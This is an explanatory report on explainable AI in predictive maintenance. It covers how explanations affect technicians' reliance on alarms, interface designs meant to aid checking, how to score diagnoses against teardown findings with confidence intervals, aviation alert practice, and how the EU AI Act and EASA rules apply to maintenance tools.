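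Technicians may also mistake a sensor named in an explanation for a part to replace. The label "Bearing temperature: 80% of the alarm" means that this reading contributed most to the model's output, but a technician could easily read it as an 80% chance that the bearing is bad, or as a reason to replace the temperature sensor. The bearing may be healthy, as in the gearbox with overheated cooling water. A longer label would be safer, such as "this reading contributed most to the alarm, but the cause may be elsewhere."

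A convincing explanation can also lead a technician to stop searching too early. If the work order lists a predicted pit in the outer ring and the technician finds one, they may consider the diagnosis complete and not look for the root cause. Machines can also have several faults at once. The door-sensor circuit at Pennsylvania State University had four, and the session continued until the participant had replaced all the faulty parts or tried to diagnose every part, but on a factory floor, a technician may stop as soon as the machine restarts.

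Another risk of text explanations is that they can turn weak evidence into a coherent story. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier research found people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logical consistency. The drone experiment's chat results fit this pattern.

An unfamiliar explanation can cause the opposite error, leading an experienced analyst to reject a correct alarm. This may happen when a damaged bearing lacks the classic fault frequency and the heatmap highlights an unexpected part of the spectrum. The Warwick finding that experts relied less on explanations could therefore reflect good judgement in some cases and missed faults in others.

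### The case for showing explanations anyway

Hiding the explanation does not protect people from wrong advice. In the drone experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict still abandoned 43% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and they made the fewest correct decisions overall. At Siemens, workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI alone because they rejected too many correct predictions. A maintenance technician might similarly dismiss a real alarm because nothing on the screen shows where to look.

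Explanations also helped people without specialist knowledge. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to online workers, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. This is encouraging for plants with inexperienced staff, although the online workers could also compare each board with a picture of a good one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) concludes that explaining a prediction does not inevitably lead people to over-rely on it.

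### Interfaces that help people check

Examples may work better than lists of influential features. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased over-reliance on the AI. Example-based explanations led to better performance than feature-based ones and helped people working with the AI do better than either alone. Maintenance software that retrieves similar past cases should include at least one false alarm, if the records contain one, so that the technician has a reason to consider that the current alarm may also be false.

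Another approach is to explain why the AI chose one option rather than the one the technician probably had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people naturally want this comparison. Ordinary explanations leave it out, which may be partly why people's own skills often stagnate or decline when they rely on AI. In an experiment with 628 people, the researchers found that explanations comparing the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make can improve people's own decision-making.

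A technician who hears a vibrating pump might suspect an unbalanced rotor. A contrastive explanation could read: "Outer-ring damage is more likely than imbalance. The envelope peaks repeat at 88 Hz, close to the calculated outer-ring frequency of 88.4 Hz. Imbalance would mainly cause vibration at the shaft speed, 24.7 Hz." The technician can check both frequencies and may recognize the difference without help next time. But to choose the right comparison, the software needs a good estimate of what the technician suspects.

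Nguyen and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think before they decide. For instance, maintenance software could keep the replacement order locked until the technician enters a reading from a hand-held sensor. The researchers did not test such a feature, but their participants recorded a decision before using the interface and still gave up most of their right answers when an explanation supported a wrong verdict. Asking for a first opinion is therefore unlikely to be enough unless people also have to gather or examine evidence that could contradict the AI.

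*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance, and would work better than always showing explanations. For machine alarms, the software would first have to estimate the technician's trust and assess whether low trust is justified. If technicians distrust a model because its last ten alarms were false, explanations supporting the next alarm could make their decisions worse.

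Shortening the list would be easier but would probably help only a little. The Pennsylvania State researchers calculated that showing the two most likely parts instead of all nine would reduce the load on working memory by 15% and save 8.4 seconds, less than 2% of the average time with the AI aid. They did not test this with participants. A list of two could also omit the true cause, so the software should keep the other candidates one click away.

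ITEA's *Explain guidebook human centered explainable AI for process industries* adds that the order and timing of events in a plant can be as important as the readings themselves. A bar chart of sensor importance leaves out order and timing. If a timeline shows the bearing temperature starting to rise two days after a lubricant change, the technician can investigate that change and confirm its date in the maintenance log.

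Before adopting any of these designs, a plant can run a small trial with past alarms whose causes it knows. Technicians would write down a diagnosis and a next step, see the advice with or without the explanation, and then decide again. The trial should include enough wrong advice to measure RSR. With only two cases of wrong advice per person, as for each display in the hydraulic experiment, a technician can score 0%, 50% or 100%, and someone who starts with the wrong answer in both gets no score.

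## Checking diagnoses against what repairs find

A trial with past alarms works only if the plant knows what was wrong with each machine. Plants learn this from teardown findings, which are what people see when they open or replace the suspect part. For a system in service, these findings are the best available evidence of what was wrong. A technician can see which part is damaged and usually how, but the root cause often lies outside the part, and dismantling the machine can destroy the evidence for it. For example, once the motor is off its base, nobody can measure how well its shaft was aligned with the pump.

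### Scoring a diagnosis

A fair score needs two records that did not influence each other:

1. Before anyone opens the machine, the software saves its ranked parts, failure modes and root causes, with the date and the model version. Nobody can edit this record later.
2. The technician takes a grease sample and makes the measurements that dismantling would prevent, such as alignment and shaft voltage.
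3. Someone who has not seen the ranking examines the removed part, photographs it and writes down the finding. The technician on the job usually has to read the work order, so this may be a colleague in the workshop or the bearing's supplier.
4. Another person compares the two records and marks the part, the failure mode and the root cause separately as right, wrong or not established.
5. The plant reopens the case after the new bearing has run for as long as the old one did. If the damage is back, either the root cause on file was wrong or the repair did not correct it.

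The last step is necessary because a teardown can provide evidence for a root cause but cannot confirm that correcting it stopped the failure from coming back.

Suppose the saved diagnosis for pump 12 is a pit in the outer ring of the motor bearing, with misalignment ranked as the most likely cause, dirty grease second and stray current third. The workshop finds small craters in a grey washboard pattern on the outer ring, and the technician had measured a high shaft voltage, which together point to stray current. The system identified the part and the pit correctly but ranked the true cause last. Counting the root cause as correct because it is on the list would be too generous, since a list of the three usual causes will nearly always contain the true one. The plant should score the first choice and separately record the true cause's rank.

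### What 30 cases can establish

Suppose the plant collects 30 confirmed cases and the system named the right part in 24. The rate is 80%, but another 30 cases would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much uncertainty the small sample leaves. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 24 out of 30, the interval runs from about 63% to just over 90%. If the system also named the right failure mode in 18 cases and the right root cause in 12, the results are:

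| What the system named | Right, out of 30 | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part | 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Failure mode | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Root cause | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that teardowns confirmed 80% of the diagnoses. But in 18 of the 30 cases, a technician who corrected only the cause the system named would have put the new part back into the conditions that ruined the old one. The data show that the system finds the right part more often than not, but not that it finds the root cause more often than not, since the interval for root causes includes rates on both sides of 50%.

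Even the 40% may reflect little skill. If poor lubrication was the true cause in 11 of the 30 cases, diagnosing it every time would have scored 37%. The plant should therefore always report the score from guessing the most common cause beside the system's own.

The interval narrows slowly as cases are added. With 8 correct out of 10, it runs from 49% to 94%, and with 240 out of 300, from 75% to 84%. The formula also requires the cases to be independent. If ten of the 30 bearings came from one pump with a bent base, those ten cases mostly give information about that pump, and the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

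### Parts that nobody examined

Most plants do not send every old bearing to a workshop. Suppose the 30 cases came from 50 replacements. In another 6, the workshop examined the part and found no fault, and the remaining 14 parts went straight into the scrap bin. The rate for naming the right part now depends on how the plant counts:

| Way of counting | Right | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only parts with a confirmed fault | 24 of 30 | 80% |
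| Parts with no fault found count as errors | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Scrapped parts also count as errors | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| All 20 unconfirmed parts count as right | 44 of 50 | 88% |

The true rate lies somewhere between 48% and 88%, but no formula can determine where. The scrapped parts may also differ from those examined, since a plant is more likely to examine an expensive gearbox than a cheap bearing. The plant can reduce this problem by having the software randomly select a third of all removed parts for examination before anyone knows their condition. It also needs a separate count of faults that never raised an alarm, which it can take from breakdowns and routine overhauls.

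When tests find no fault in a replaced part, the diagnosis is hard to score. The alarm may have been false, or the fault may have been elsewhere, such as in a loose connector that the technician reseated during the replacement. The part may also have a fault that appears only when it is hot or under load, which a test on a cold bench would miss. If the symptom returns with the new part, the old one was probably healthy. If the symptom disappears, the cause could have been either a bad part or a loose connector. The plant should record the case as "not established" until someone can tell, and publish the number of such cases next to the rate.

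### Logs that repeat the system's answer

A technician with a full schedule may close a work order by copying the diagnosis printed on it. Suppose the system names the right root cause 40% of the time, and technicians copy its answer in half of all cases and investigate the other half properly. The logged cause will match the system's diagnosis in all of the copied cases and 40% of the others, or 70% overall, even though the system is still right only 40% of the time.

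If engineers retrain the model on this log, it will learn to repeat the system's own mistakes, which now make up 30% of all labels. It will also score well on test cases from the same log, a form of the leakage that inflates benchmark results. Engineers should therefore record each label's origin, such as "workshop finding" or "copied from work order", and keep a set of independently examined cases out of training.

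When maintenance prevents a failure, it also prevents the plant from seeing when that failure would have happened. Suppose the model predicts that a bearing has 300 hours left and the plant replaces it after 100. A teardown can show that the bearing was damaged, but not how much longer it would have lasted. If a script labels every machine that didn't break down as healthy, the next training set will record this correct alarm as a false one. To check predictions of remaining life, engineers can run some removed bearings to failure on a test rig, or keep a machine running under close watch if that is safe and the machine is cheap to lose.

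### Evidence from aircraft in service

Airlines and aircraft makers have long collected removal records, but measuring alerts against them is difficult. Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice write in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025) that alert performance is often "measured prematurely or not at all". They recommend a waiting period after each new alert goes live, its length depending on how often the alert and the failure occur. Effectiveness is easiest to measure once the volume of alerts and the airlines' use of them have settled, but the measurement still depends on the available removal and logbook data.

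Their framework must handle thousands of alerts, so it first ranks them by how airlines respond. Alerts that users mostly accept and complete rank high, and those that users reject or leave to expire rank low. Engineers calculate precision and recall, which take more effort, only for the lowest-ranked alerts. They also check whether something else, such as a shortage of spare parts, explains the low ranking.

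Ranking alerts by how much technicians rely on them saves work, but it doesn't measure whether the diagnoses are correct. An alert that persuades technicians to replace the wrong part would rank high and skip the detailed check. Adding a random sample of high-ranking alerts to that check would fix this with a modest amount of extra work.

The paper's main example is a valve on the Boeing 737 MAX that regulates cooling air to keep hot air drawn from the engine below 390 °F. Maintenance messages about the valve had become a leading cause of schedule interruptions. The supplier found that the usual failure was a torn seal in the actuator. Boeing then built an alert for seals that were starting to tear. The first version used full flight recordings, which took one to two days to arrive, and a later one ran on board in real time.

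Here the engineers knew from the physical finding what to look for before they built the model. The lasting remedy was the supplier's modified valve rather than earlier replacement. It greatly reduced the failures and made the alerts obsolete on aircraft that have it. Airlines now want alerts for the modified valve, but its failure modes are less clear, and Boeing expects to need measurements of motor current that the aircraft does not yet transmit. Teardown findings can therefore stop being valid when a part's design changes. Sindewald and colleagues report no success rates for these alerts and leave quantitative results to future work.

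Other companies have published figures, though for different outcomes. Lufthansa Technik told Aviation Week, in *Predictive Maintenance’s Promise, Part 1*, that its monitoring of the same kind of engine air system identifies root causes and significantly lowers the rate of parts with no fault found. The article credits the monitoring with halving the number of grounded aircraft among A320 customers and cutting engine removal rates by 30%. These results are valuable if accurate, but they come from the vendor, and a drop in removals doesn't measure how often the named cause was right. Boeing also describes removing components early for detailed teardowns after inspections found signs of degradation. False alerts are still a concern, and Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies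 to balance accuracy and risk.

Few confirmed root-cause rates appear to have been published. IBM's figures for its deployed system, for example, do not show whether the recommended repairs worked. Outsiders can seldom calculate the rates, since public data sets rarely include work orders. A railway, wind-farm operator or factory considering such a system should ask the supplier how many alarms led to a part being removed, how many removed parts were examined, how many examinations confirmed that the part was faulty, and how many confirmed the root cause.

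### When European law requires explanation and oversight

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of the risk of over-reliance and being able to disregard the output. Neither article prescribes SHAP, heatmaps or any other explanation method. Providers must also monitor these systems after sale, and teardown records would be a natural source of evidence for that.

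The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

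A maintenance tool is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The amended Act defines this as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A tool meant only to improve efficiency can therefore still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count missed detections among such failures. They also list detecting worn parts as a safety function when neglecting those parts could harm people or property.

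For infrastructure, the tool must also be in use at an organisation that a member state has officially identified as critical. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give these examples:

| Tool | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts road maintenance as one of several safety measures | No |
| Predicts maintenance of a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |
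| Warns a power grid's control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |
| Detects worn parts of infrastructure where skipping maintenance may directly lead to physical harm | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown | Yes |

The boundary is less clear than it appears in the table, because a tool that predicts pipeline maintenance also detects wear. The difference seems to be whether other safeguards would prevent the harm if the tool failed. The European Commission advises considering whether a backup system exists. By that reasoning, a plant weakens the case for an exemption if it cancels routine inspections because it trusts the model. The Commission published both drafts for consultation in May 2026, before the July amendments, but the amended law defines a safety function in almost the same words.

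A tool built into a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a safety component and the product's safety law requires an outside body to assess it. The July regulation exempted machinery from direct application of most of the Act's high-risk requirements and directed the Commission to add matching ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The pump in a factory's cooling system would therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules if separate guards and shutdowns protect people. Every company that provides or uses an AI system must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act does not require it to guarantee any particular level.

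The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 but has not yet adopted them. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The same paper covers AI tools used by approved organisations, which would include maintenance companies. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. An alarm that sends a technician to inspect a valve can be verified this way, provided the technician inspects the valve properly instead of just confirming the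 alarm. A "healthy" result that lets an airline skip the inspection can't be, because nobody looks at the valve.
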